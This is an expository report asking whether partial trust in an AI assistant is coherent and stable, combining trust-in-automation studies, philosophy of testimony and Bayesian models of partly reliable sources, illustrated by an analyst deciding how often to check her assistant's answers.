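# Is partial trust in an AI system coherent and stable?

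## What partial trust means and what would make it stable

Partial trust in an AI system means using its output without accepting all of it. A user believes some answers, discounts others and checks some of the rest. Engineers and psychologists studied the same practice with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers long before chatbots existed, and philosophers have asked a related question about how people learn from what others tell them. Partial trust may be incoherent, if having to check a source means not trusting it. It may also be unstable, if people who start out cautious end up accepting everything or no longer using the system.

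Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant 200 factual questions a week. The assistant answers 96% of them correctly, so about eight answers a week are wrong. Checking an answer takes her three minutes and, we assume for simplicity, always reveals any error. Each error she misses takes her 60 minutes to repair later. She would spend ten hours a week checking everything, or about eight hours on repairs if she checked nothing. The two totals are close because the assistant's 4% error rate is close to the break-even rate, at which checking an answer takes as much time as it can be expected to save.

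### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals in situations where it could fail to. This wording follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, whose definition most later work on the subject has adopted. Reliance and checking are behaviours. Reliance means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Checking means making an effort to find out whether a particular output is right, before or after acting on it.

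Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain. Beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use if time, workload and other constraints allow. The chain can break at several points, so trust, reliance and checking can each change without the other two. If the analyst's employer tells her to route every question through the assistant, her reliance goes up without her opinion of it improving. If she reads about invented answers from a similar product, her trust may fall while she carries on as before because she has no alternative. If her firm buys a database that cuts the time for a check from three minutes to one, she will probably check more, though she thinks no worse of the assistant and acts on just as many of its answers.

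Such gaps between trust and reliance occur in practice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts.

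The evidence on whether trust reduces checking is mixed. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, of whom 36.6% agreed that they generally trust the answers and 67.3% that they double-check before acting. The correlation between the two was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That rules out a strong link but not a weak one, and because the survey measured each with a single question, noise may have weakened the correlation. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded behaviour instead. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot set up to be wrong about half the time, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. People with more trust in chatbots were clearly less likely to consult websites outside AI tools. The researchers measured trust only after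 the task, so the task may have affected it, but logged visits are still better evidence of checking than people's recollections. The most likely reading is that trust does reduce checking but is a poor guide to how often a particular person checks.

Some theorists prefer not to separate trust from monitoring. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as monitoring less often when monitoring is costly, which makes trust observable. But this definition also makes "I trust it and I check it" close to a contradiction, although many of Pyae's respondents seem to be in roughly that position. It would also settle by definition a question that evidence ought to settle, so this report continues to treat trust as an attitude.

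### Three forms of partial trust

Under graded trust, partial trust is a degree of belief in what the system says, somewhere between ignoring it and accepting it. The analyst starts by giving each answer a 96% chance of being right and adjusts for what else she knows. An answer that clashes with a figure she remembers might drop to 80%. Leaving such an answer unchecked would lose her 12 minutes on average, four times as long as a check takes, so she looks it up. She puts an answer that fits everything she knows into her report without checking it.

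Many people describe their own habits as something like partial trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reports that 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they verify selectively, for instance when the stakes are high or an answer looks odd. Selective trust helps only if people trust the model more when it is more likely to be right, and their sense that an answer looks odd is a weak guide to that. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who judged a question too hard for a chatbot were much less inclined to agree with its answer, and that the effect was of similar size whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Participants gave this judgement after answering, however, so some of them may have been justifying a disagreement they had already reached.

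Scope-limited trust means relying fully on an AI system for some kinds of task and not at all for others. Suppose that 150 of the analyst's questions concern company registers, where the assistant makes two errors a week, and 50 concern recent court rulings, where it makes six. She accepts the register answers without checking them and researches the rulings herself. This reduces her exposure from eight errors a week to two, but she has to do a quarter of the work by hand. She needs what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust in particular functions of a system rather than in the system as a whole. She also needs to know which kinds of task the assistant handles reliably, and these may change when the developer updates the model.

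Under sampled checking, a person relies on all outputs of a kind but checks only a fraction of them. If the analyst checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, she spends an hour a week and catches fewer than one of the eight errors on average. Checking and repairing the remaining errors take about 492 minutes, slightly more than the 480 she would lose by checking nothing. Sampling is still useful because it gives her a running estimate of the assistant's error rate and some chance of noticing if the rate goes up.

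Bashir and colleagues include a strategy of this sort in their game-theoretic model of users and AI developers. The user checks every time until she has seen a set number of good results in a row, then keeps using the system and checks only with some fixed probability. If a check turns up bad behaviour, she goes back to checking every time. In the model a developer is either safe or unsafe, so the user can infer from one bad result that the developer is unsafe. The analyst's assistant, however, makes some errors even when its reliability hasn't changed. If the analyst required 50 correct answers in a row before moving to one check in ten, she would have to check about 170 answers on average to get there, and a routine error would send her back after roughly 250 more. She would be checking every answer for about 40% of her questions, even though the assistant's reliability had stayed the same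 throughout.

### Coherence and stability

Whether a stance like the analyst's is coherent is a separate question from whether she will keep to it. A stance is coherent if its beliefs and its rules for changing them do not contradict each other. Suppose she believes that the assistant gets 4% of answers wrong, and so expects eight mistakes a week, but resolves to abandon it the first time she catches one. That rule does not fit her belief, because she already expected to find mistakes. A rule to reconsider if she found 20 errors in 200 checks would fit it well enough.

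A stance is stable if the person returns to it after a small disturbance, such as one error, a run of successes or a busy week. The idea comes from the study of equilibrium, a level at which nothing pushes the person to change. Suppose the analyst's equilibrium is to act on 90% of the assistant's answers, and a bad week lowers this to 80%. The equilibrium is stable if each following week closes half the gap, because she goes to 85%, then 87.5%, and is soon back near 90%. It is unstable if each week widens the gap by a fifth, because she goes to 78%, then 75.6%, and eventually stops using the assistant.

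High trust can be fragile and low trust can be stable, as *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) illustrates with a mathematical model of public trust. In the model, trust is stable if small departures from its resting level shrink from step to step and unstable if they grow, however high or low that level is. The model concerns whole populations, but the same distinction between level and stability applies to a single user.

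A person's stance toward an AI system can also be coherent without being stable, or the reverse. The analyst might have a sensible sampling plan, skip it in one busy week and never resume it. Someone else's stance might last for years but be incoherent, if they insist that nothing the assistant produces deserves belief while pasting its answers into every report.

A person's trust in an AI system may stay the same only because nothing has disturbed it, or because the person did not register the disturbance. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on three kinds of task. After each trial, participants learned whether the system had been right and then reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the reported belief did not change. The researchers note that people may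 have ignored the feedback, or may have changed their belief by too little to bother moving the slider. Only a return to an earlier level of trust after a disturbance would show stability, and neither explanation involves one.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, reports that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time, and that early experience can anchor behaviour after a system's performance has changed. A questionnaire showing steady trust is therefore weak evidence that people's use of the system is also steady.

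### Calibration, misuse and drift

A stable level of trust can still be wrong if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how reliable the system is on the task at hand. In a 1997 paper on people and automation, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See tie both to poor calibration, with misuse resulting from trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and disuse from trust that falls short of them. As an example of misuse, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took it off course until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

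Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for appropriate reliance should be. Raees and Papangelis consider reliance appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so accepting any wrong answer counts as over-reliance. By that test, the analyst over-relies about eight times a week if she checks nothing, even though checking everything would take her two hours more. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation may be right even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome, and that less monitoring can best balance the effort of checking against the chance of a fault. Their standard is more useful for judging a policy that covers hundreds of answers, but the stricter test is still good for finding out whether people can spot errors at all.

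Drift is a change in reliance or checking that the system's reliability does not justify. Suppose the analyst checks one answer in ten in January and none in June. If the assistant's accuracy has risen from 96% to 99%, leaving only two errors a week, she has responded sensibly to a better tool, but if it is still 96%, she has drifted. On the figures above, the drift saves her a few minutes a week but leaves her without a way to notice if the assistant gets worse. A few weeks of finding no errors could easily cause it, since at 96% accuracy a random sample of 20 answers contains no error in 44% of weeks.

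Drift can also go the other way, as when one embarrassing mistake leads her to check everything for months. Calibration can fail even without drift if her questions become harder and she changes nothing.

### Two expectations about what happens over time

The literature contains two competing predictions about how partial trust changes over time. One is that it moves to an extreme. Lee and See describe a feedback loop between trust and use, and argue that it can lead people to adopt either fully automatic or fully manual control. Two operators whose trust differs slightly at first may end up far apart, because the one who tries the system sees it work while the one who holds back learns little about it.

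On the other expectation, people settle at a level that fits their experience. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, list stabilisation over repeated interactions as one of three properties of trust in automation. The other two are that present trust depends on trust a moment earlier, and that failures weigh more than successes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model with all three. Each success adds an amount *s* to a running total in the system's favour and each failure adds an amount *f* to a total against it. Predicted trust is the favourable total as a share of both. For a system with constant reliability *r*, trust approaches

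*r s* / (*r s* + (1 − *r*) *f*).

If the analyst weighed successes and failures equally, her trust would settle at 0.96, the assistant's reliability. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration, it would settle at about 0.91, which is stable but somewhat too low.

Much of the disagreement arises from different assumptions about what people observe. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the user sees every outcome, whatever she does. The analyst learns whether an answer was right only if she checks it or an error surfaces later, so the less she checks, the less evidence she has for correcting her trust. Averages can also hide instability. Yang and colleagues describe stabilisation in the average person, but if half of a group came to accept everything and the other half gave up the system, average reliance would stay at 50% even though nobody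 relied on it half the time. Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 individuals and found three patterns: the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 participants consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, 63 on none, and only 54 on one to five. This resembles the distribution that would result if partial trust decayed to the extremes. But the task was short and the differences between participants largely predated it, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone had moved to an extreme from the middle.

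## Whether a source can be trusted in part

Several philosophical accounts each raise a problem for some version of partial trust, but none rules it out altogether. They appear to support the suspicion that an analyst who accepts most of her assistant's answers and checks the rest is being inconsistent, since if she really trusted it she would have no need to check. On one account, to trust is to stop asking questions. On another, it is to believe a speaker instead of weighing her words as evidence. On a third, an authority's word replaces one's own reasons.

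### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that one form of trust is relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but does not trust it, because she checks it before each step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about other things as she walks. On this account, trusting a source of information in some domain means having an attitude of not questioning the information it provides there. This attitude combines a disposition to accept each piece of information at once with a second disposition to deflect questions about whether to do so. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they cannot keep re-examining everything they depend on.

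Taken strictly, this would make "I trust it but I check it" a contradiction. But dispositions vary in strength, so Nguyen allows that people trust more or less unreservedly. They also nearly always trust a thing for particular functions, such as a doctor for medicine but not for jazz. People can also question some of what a source says and still trust it. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films can have good reason to doubt one claim about a film's cast and still accept the rest. Nguyen also describes a researcher who studies how fallible memory is, including her own, but still trusts her memory as long as she acts on particular memories without questioning them.

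Nguyen's account of trust does exclude a readiness to question any answer whenever some consideration comes up. He calls this neutral state non-trust, and it fits the analyst's graded approach fairly well, since she looks up any answer that clashes with a figure she remembers. His argument doesn't suggest that non-trust is confused. Non-trust takes more attention than trust, but the extra attention is sometimes worthwhile. Nguyen warns that a complex technology such as a search engine can change without its users knowing, so people who use it unquestioningly risk having part of their own thinking altered without noticing.

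### Trust as believing the speaker

Other philosophers identify trust by the reason behind a belief. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, imagines a woman accused of an important error who says she is innocent and asks her friends to trust her word. If one of them instead works out how likely she is to be telling the truth and counts her statement as good evidence, he is treating her "like a good thermometer", Hieronymi writes. If she turned out to be lying, he would be disappointed, but she would not have betrayed him.

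Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that to tell someone something is to invite their trust, and that this invitation gives them a reason to believe that does not come from evidence. Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, explains the assurance theory, which develops this idea, using two cases from the philosopher Paul Grice. A photograph of Mrs X with a lover would inform Mr X even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would inform him only if he saw that someone meant to inform him by it. Telling works like the drawing, except that the speaker also takes responsibility for the truth of what the hearer comes to believe. A hearer who trusts the speaker accepts that assurance.

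Faulkner distinguishes two senses of "trust". Predictive trust is reliance together with a belief that things will turn out as expected. People have it when they trust ice to hold their weight, or when someone without keys trusts that a colleague who always comes in early will be there to open the door. Affective trust is an expectation of a person, who can then let the truster down. In Faulkner's view, affective trust involves neither doubt nor rational assessment.

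These arguments concern what a belief rests on and leave open how strong it is. Hieronymi says that trust and belief both come in degrees, and that people trust someone to do something only as far as they trustingly believe she will do it. She also explains the apparent contradiction of trusting someone they doubt. A man who tells a friend a secret to build the friendship, though he is unsure she will keep it, entrusts the secret to her without fully trusting her.

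Hieronymi's distinction does constrain partial trust in one way. Richard Holton, whom she is answering, held that a person can decide to trust a speaker for practical reasons and so come to believe her. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable, because a rational person who saw that it came from a process unconnected with its truth would give it up. People can entrust their bodies or their secrets for practical reasons, but not their beliefs. A deadline may therefore give the analyst a good reason to put an unchecked answer in her report, but not to be more confident that the answer is right. If she lets the convenience of not checking raise her confidence, her stance becomes incoherent, whether she trusts the assistant partly or completely.

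### Whether an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski's theory of epistemic authority seems to leave the least room for graded trust. She defines an authority as someone whose beliefs a person conscientiously judges more likely than her own efforts to lead her to beliefs that will survive her reflection. A review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes two conditions that she models on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Under preemption, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces the person's other relevant reasons rather than adding to them. Under content-independence, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that. If the assistant were an authority in this sense, the analyst should not lower her confidence in an answer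 because it clashes with her memory.

The case for preemption, which goes back to Raz, is that someone who overrules a more reliable source whenever she disagrees with it will do worse than someone who always follows it. Suppose the analyst asks 350 yes-or-no questions whose answers she has some memory of. The assistant gets 14 wrong, its usual 4%. Her memory is wrong on 50, including two that the assistant also gets wrong. They disagree on 60 questions, and if she went with her memory on all of them, she would correct 12 errors and introduce 48.

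So far the example favours Zagzebski, but the analyst can also check the assistant's answers. Looking up all 60 disputed answers would take her three hours, and catching the 12 errors would save her 12 hours of repairs. She would do worse relying on her memory instead of the assistant, but her memory is good at showing her where the assistant has gone wrong. She would lose that help if she let the assistant's word replace her own reasons. The argument for replacement works when the only alternative to following an authority is following oneself, but it is much weaker when a person can find out more.

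Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that replacement gives bad results when a layperson and an authority already share a belief, or both lean towards it to some degree. If the two have separate evidence, for instance, learning that they agree ought to make the layperson surer than either body of evidence would alone. Under replacement, she would have to disregard her own evidence. Another objection is that replacement leaves people defenceless against absurd advice. Defenders answer that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day should stop treating that doctor as an authority. But to realise this, the patient must still use some of the reasons that the doctor's word was supposed to replace.

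The main alternative is to add an expert's word to one's other evidence and weigh it all together. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey rejects any general policy, whether of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own or of always replacing one's own with them, but in later work she defends weighing the total evidence. Graded trust fits this approach naturally. The analyst does have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the assistant took its answer from a web page she has already read, its agreement with that page gives her almost no new evidence.

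### Trust as a matter of evidence

For reductionists about testimony, graded trust needs no special defence. David Hume held that people have reason to believe reports because experience has shown them how often such reports are true. In Elizabeth Fricker's more recent version, hearers should assess the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. As Faulkner states the position, a hearer is justified in believing what she hears only if her other beliefs support the judgement that it is probably true, given that this speaker said it. This evidence can be strong or weak, and trust varies with it. The probability models in the next section quantify this.

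Anti-reductionists follow Thomas Reid, who compared the right to believe others with the right to believe one's senses, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Knowledge on Trust*. They hold that people may take testimony at face value unless they have a reason not to. Whether this default extends to AI systems depends on what justifies it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists several proposals, including the nature of reason, social norms of truth-telling, and a rule that people should assert only what they know. An assistant's answers are as intelligible as a person's, which may be enough for the first proposal. It is much less clear that a language model has taken on the social norms that make strangers worth believing. Until someone settles that, it is safer for a user to ask for evidence of reliability, as reductionists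 do.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Faulkner objects that reductionism "over-intellectualizes" belief in testimony, because people usually trust a speaker rather than assess her reliability before believing her. The objection has some force for friends and colleagues but less for software, since a user doesn't wrong the assistant by tallying its mistakes.

Watchfulness doesn't have to involve deliberate calculation either. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people have psychological mechanisms that guard them against misinformation while they go on accepting most of what others tell them. They compare this to walking on a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also track one another's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone walks erratically. Some of the mechanisms respond to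 the source's competence and goodwill, and others to how well a claim fits with what the hearer already believes. On this view, the opposite of vigilance is blind trust, and ordinary trust is compatible with a good deal of vigilance.

Sperber and colleagues thus describe partial trust as something people do all the time. It may not work as well with an AI system, because vigilance depends on the cues that trigger it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research showing that users may treat fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it does not reflect accuracy. If the undiscriminating doubt that Yazan and colleagues observed is typical, users' own sense of what is plausible may not make up for this.

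### Whether checking destroys trust

The philosopher Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive a car straight home, then secretly drives behind to make sure. By the end of the journey, the follower no longer seems to trust the driver. A little monitoring does not destroy trust, and neither do some precautions. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance still trusts the teenager, because the insurance limits the harm if something goes wrong, whereas following the car is an attempt to stop anything going wrong. By that test, an analyst still trusts an AI assistant if she records where she used each answer so that she can correct it later, but not if she looks up each answer before using it.

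Following the car is wrong partly because it insults the driver. G. E. M. Anscombe and J. L. Austin both held that refusing to believe someone can insult her. Faulkner explains that a speaker resents this because she expects her hearer to defer to her, and instead finds him treating her statement as evidence. A friend who feels this resentment may confide less in future, so checking on her can make her a worse source.

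Instruments do not react this way; a thermometer reads the same whether or not a second one hangs beside it. Testing an object can also produce trust in it. Nguyen describes a training method in which beginning climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until they are bored. Their evidence that the rope will hold becomes confidence they no longer think about.

The most important similarity between an AI assistant and the instrument is that checking an answer elsewhere doesn't affect the accuracy of the next one. When the analyst checks an answer against a company register outside the conversation, the assistant receives no sign of it. But a language model, unlike a thermometer, may change its answer when a user questions it in the conversation, so asking an assistant whether it is sure is a poor check. Karnatak and colleagues accordingly hold that a trustworthy system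 should keep signalling its limits appropriately when users ask for confirmation or question an output.

Users may still feel that checking an assistant's answers is like checking up on a person. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people apply social rules to machines and attribute human qualities to AI. A user who avoids checking an answer out of something like politeness misunderstands what the assistant is. It is unclear how common this is, but trust and double-checking were unrelated in Pyae's survey, which gives no sign that most users feel a conflict between them.

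Baier's worry may also apply to the person doing the checking, whose trust could weaken as she checks. That makes sense for affective trust, because searching for evidence replaces it with something else. But predictive trust is a belief about reliability, so checking should strengthen it if it is well founded.

### Whether people can trust an AI system or only rely on it

Everett and colleagues describe a standard claim in philosophy that genuine trust requires the trusted party to have goodwill or a capacity for commitment. On this view, an AI system has neither, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair but cannot trust it. Some philosophers call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". But Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1996 that people can trust only agents, including artificial ones, and Nguyen thinks that people can trust ropes and the ground.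 Ordinary speakers seem to side with the more permissive philosophers. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence of how people think and speak, but much weaker evidence that the permissive view is right.

A narrower dispute is whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Some scholars have argued that a highly accurate system can have authority over people, who would then be obliged to rely on its predictions. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this, arguing that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. Hauswald (2025) examines the arguments on both sides for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mizrahi replies in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) that if these models cannot take responsibility or answer for what they produce, they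 cannot be epistemic authorities.

Other recent work focuses on what AI systems do and sets aside their inner nature. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, starts from the observation that AI systems can act much like experts, so people must choose which of these "pseudoexperts" to rely on. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google argue that a system's effects on people matter for ethics and safety whether or not it can form justified beliefs. They would base trust on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour. Karnatak and colleagues hold that a system deserves reliance when a user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, verify it, contest it or decline to rely on it. On their account, being able to check an output is part of what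 makes reliance reasonable.

Mizrahi's point about responsibility matters in practice even for those who don't share his conclusion. When a colleague vouches for a figure, the analyst has his assurance as well as his record. The assistant's confident sentence reads like an assurance, but nobody has taken responsibility for that particular answer, though its developer may stand behind the product in general. The analyst can therefore rely only on the assistant's record and whatever else she knows.

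This greatly weakens the argument from assurance. If real trust excludes weighing a source's words as evidence, and an AI system is the wrong kind of thing for real trust, then a user cannot wrong the system by weighing its words as evidence. The thermometer stance is right towards the assistant, even though it is a failing towards a friend. Philosophers who accept both premises might insist that partial trust in AI needs another name, but they have no reason to call it incoherent. If later systems became capable of real commitments, the first premise would matter again, though Hieronymi's account would still allow people to trust them to a degree.

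### How a novice can set a degree of trust

A user who bases her trust on evidence about the assistant has to get that evidence, but often she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Alvin Goldman examines this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

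Most of Goldman's signs of expertise apply to AI systems, but less strongly. Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot follow the arguments might still notice which expert answers objections more readily. Language models produce ready answers to almost anything, so this sign loses most of its value. He also argues that agreement counts only to the extent that the others reached their views independently, so a guru's followers add nothing by repeating him. Two assistants trained on much the same text may share errors, so their agreement may count for less. Published tests can stand in for appraisals by qualified judges if the test questions resemble the user's own. Tests run by outsiders are preferable because developers have a commercial interest in the results.

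Goldman thinks a source's past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust it, but a novice seems unable to use that record because she cannot tell whether past answers were right. He replies that she may be able to check a claim at a later time even if she cannot check it when it is made. For example, she cannot assess an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain day, but she can see for herself whether it occurs.

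However, an AI system's record on the questions the analyst can check may be a poor guide to the rest. Karnatak and colleagues note that these systems perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on related ones. If the analyst could check only the assistant's answers about company registers, she would estimate its error rate at a little over 1%, but its answers about court rulings were wrong 12% of the time. Human experts have uneven abilities too, but a lawyer who is right about the rulings a client can check has usually had the training to be right about others.

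A novice can therefore set a reasonable degree of trust for a class of tasks if someone competent has tested the system on such tasks. Adjusting her trust for each answer is much harder. Systems that show their evidence may help, but Karnatak and colleagues point out that a list of citations is not enough, since a user also has to be able to tell whether a source supports the particular claim.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a further difficulty, a tension between using evidence to pick out an authority and believing what it says on its authority. The tension is manageable if the first comes before the second. Faulkner allows that a hearer may reason about whether to accept what a speaker says, and on that basis decide to believe it on the speaker's authority. Similarly, a novice can use evidence to choose a system for a kind of task and then accept its answers on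 tasks of that kind.

### Which forms of partial trust each account permits

| Account | Graded trust | Scope-limited trust | Sampled checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Only as a stronger or weaker disposition not to question | Yes | Yes, if the user still accepts particular answers |
| Believing the speaker (Hieronymi, Faulkner) | Yes for Hieronymi, but an error rate cannot be its basis | Yes | As reliance or predictive trust only |
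| Replacement of reasons (Zagzebski) | Only by adopting the authority's own degree of confidence | Yes | Yes, to test whether the source is still an authority |
| Default acceptance (Reid) | Where there is some reason for doubt | Yes | Yes, but the user has no duty to check |
| Reductionism (Hume, Fricker) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a source of evidence |
| Added evidence (Lackey) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic vigilance (Sperber) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though natural vigilance follows cues and not a random draw |

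Scope-limited trust is compatible with all seven accounts, because on each a person can trust a source for one purpose and not another. Graded trust conflicts most directly with Zagzebski's account, on which the analyst could not trust an answer less because it clashes with what she remembers.

Whether sampled checking fits Nguyen's account depends on when the checks happen. Suppose the analyst uses all 200 answers, then checks a random 20 at the end of the week. This fits the account because she did not question any answer when she used it. Like the memory researcher, she is asking how reliable her source is in general. If she instead waits to use those 20 until she has checked them, she has not trusted the assistant on them. Zagzebski could also accept the end-of-week checks, as evidence about whether the assistant deserves its authority on a kind of question. For Hieronymi and Faulkner,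 an analyst who believes the answers because of what her samples have shown is treating the assistant as an instrument. She has what Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is enough for a policy of sampled checking.

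## Probability models of a partly reliable source

The reductionist view of testimony treats trust as a matter of evidence, and probability theory makes this view precise. A user who assigns probabilities to a claim, and to a source being right or wrong about it, can calculate how much the source's answer should change her mind. If all her probabilities are consistent with one another, her partial trust is coherent. Problems arise when she replaces the calculation with a rule of thumb, such as always giving the AI half the weight, or when she has to judge the source's reliability from the same answers she is unsure about.

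### How one answer should change a belief

Take a yes-or-no claim and a source that asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The user's probability for the claim before she hears from the source is her prior, *p*. She could hear the assertion because the claim is true and the source is right, which has probability 0.9*p*, or because the claim is false and the source is wrong, which has probability 0.1(1 − *p*). By Bayes' rule, her new probability is the first of these as a share of the two together:

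0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

If the prior is 0.5, her probability that the claim is true rises to 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If the prior is 0.1, a correct assertion and a mistaken one each have probability 0.09, so her probability rises only to 0.5. She trusts the source equally in both cases, and the results differ because the second claim was less likely to begin with.

The calculation is simpler in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. An assertion from this source multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or nine, whatever the prior odds. This multiplier is a natural measure of graded trust. A user who ignores a source gives it a multiplier of one, while a user who accepts whatever it says gives it a very large one. The multiplier depends on both error rates, so a source that asserts 90% of true claims but also 80% of false ones has a multiplier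 of 1.125, which raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.53.

The same reasoning explains how the probability that an answer is correct can drop from 96% to 80% when it contradicts the analyst's memory. On the yes-or-no questions described earlier, her memory was right six times in seven, so the odds are 6 to 1 against an answer that contradicts it. The assistant's 96% accuracy record multiplies the odds in the answer's favour by 24, making them 4 to 1 in favour. When memory and assistant agree, the odds are 144 to 1 in favour, and the chance of an error is about 0.7%.

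### Why a fixed weight fails

Many people would find it more natural to average their own probability with the AI's, so that a user at 0.5 who gets a report of 0.9 moves to 0.7. Statisticians call the general rule linear pooling, in which the two probabilities can have unequal weights in the average.

Averaging goes wrong when a second source agrees with the first. Suppose two sources of the kind above assert the same claim, and neither is more likely to err when the other does. From a prior of 0.5, the odds go from 1 to 9 and then to 81, so the user should be about 99% sure. Either source alone would justify 0.9, and any average of the two is still 0.9. An average can't be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it, so it can't reflect the extra confidence that agreement justifies. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect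 "synergy".

Averaging a source's probability with one's own can lower confidence in a claim even when the source's evidence supports it. Suppose a user is 95% sure of a claim and learns that a source has moved from 50% to 90% on separate evidence. If she gives the source's probability half the weight, she drops to 92.5%. But the source's evidence favours the claim by a factor of nine, so she should rise to 99.4%.

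Multiplying odds avoids both problems. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, compare the two rules for a reader at 0.4 and a columnist at 0.8. Averaging gives 0.6 and multiplying gives about 0.73. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that multiplying is correct when the evidence is independent and everyone started from a prior of 0.5, but that it counts any other shared prior twice. Suppose a user and two sources all started at 0.1, and each source now reports 0.5 based on independent evidence. Averaging the reports and multiplying their odds both give 0.5. But each source's evidence must have multiplied its odds by nine to move it from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two reports together should move the user to 0.9.

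A fixed weight also makes the order of reports matter. *Testimony as Evidence* (Steele 2012) describes someone who hears one expert on a claim and another expert on a related claim, gives each half weight, and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Her final probability for the first claim is 0.584 if she hears the expert on that claim first and 0.593 if she hears the other expert first. The gap is small, but it reflects no difference in evidence. It arises because the same report at the same weight changes the odds by a different factor depending on the listener's starting probability. At half weight, a report of 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine for a user at 0.1, by 2.3 for a user at 0.5, and by less than one for the user at 0.95.

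Steele thinks averaging can be coherent. Any single step of averaging matches some Bayesian update, and a user could keep later steps consistent with Bayesian updating by changing the weights according to who has already spoken and how their opinions depend on one another. But finding the right weights then takes about as much work as the Bayesian calculation, which removes the reason for averaging.

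Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that one attractive plan for using two sources is impossible. A woman plans to adopt the forecaster Al's probability if she hears only Al, Bert's if she hears only Bert, and a fixed weighted average of the two if she hears both. If she also thinks Al and Bert might disagree, no assignment of probabilities fits her plan.

To prove this, suppose Al forecasts a 0.8 chance of rain. Her belief should then be 0.8, but it must also equal the average she expects to reach once she hears Bert. That is possible only if she expects Bert's forecast to be 0.8 too. The same holds with Al and Bert swapped. If *A* and *B* are the two forecasts, then *AB*, *A*² and *B*² all have the same expected value. The expected value of (*A* − *B*)² is therefore zero, so the forecasts never differ.

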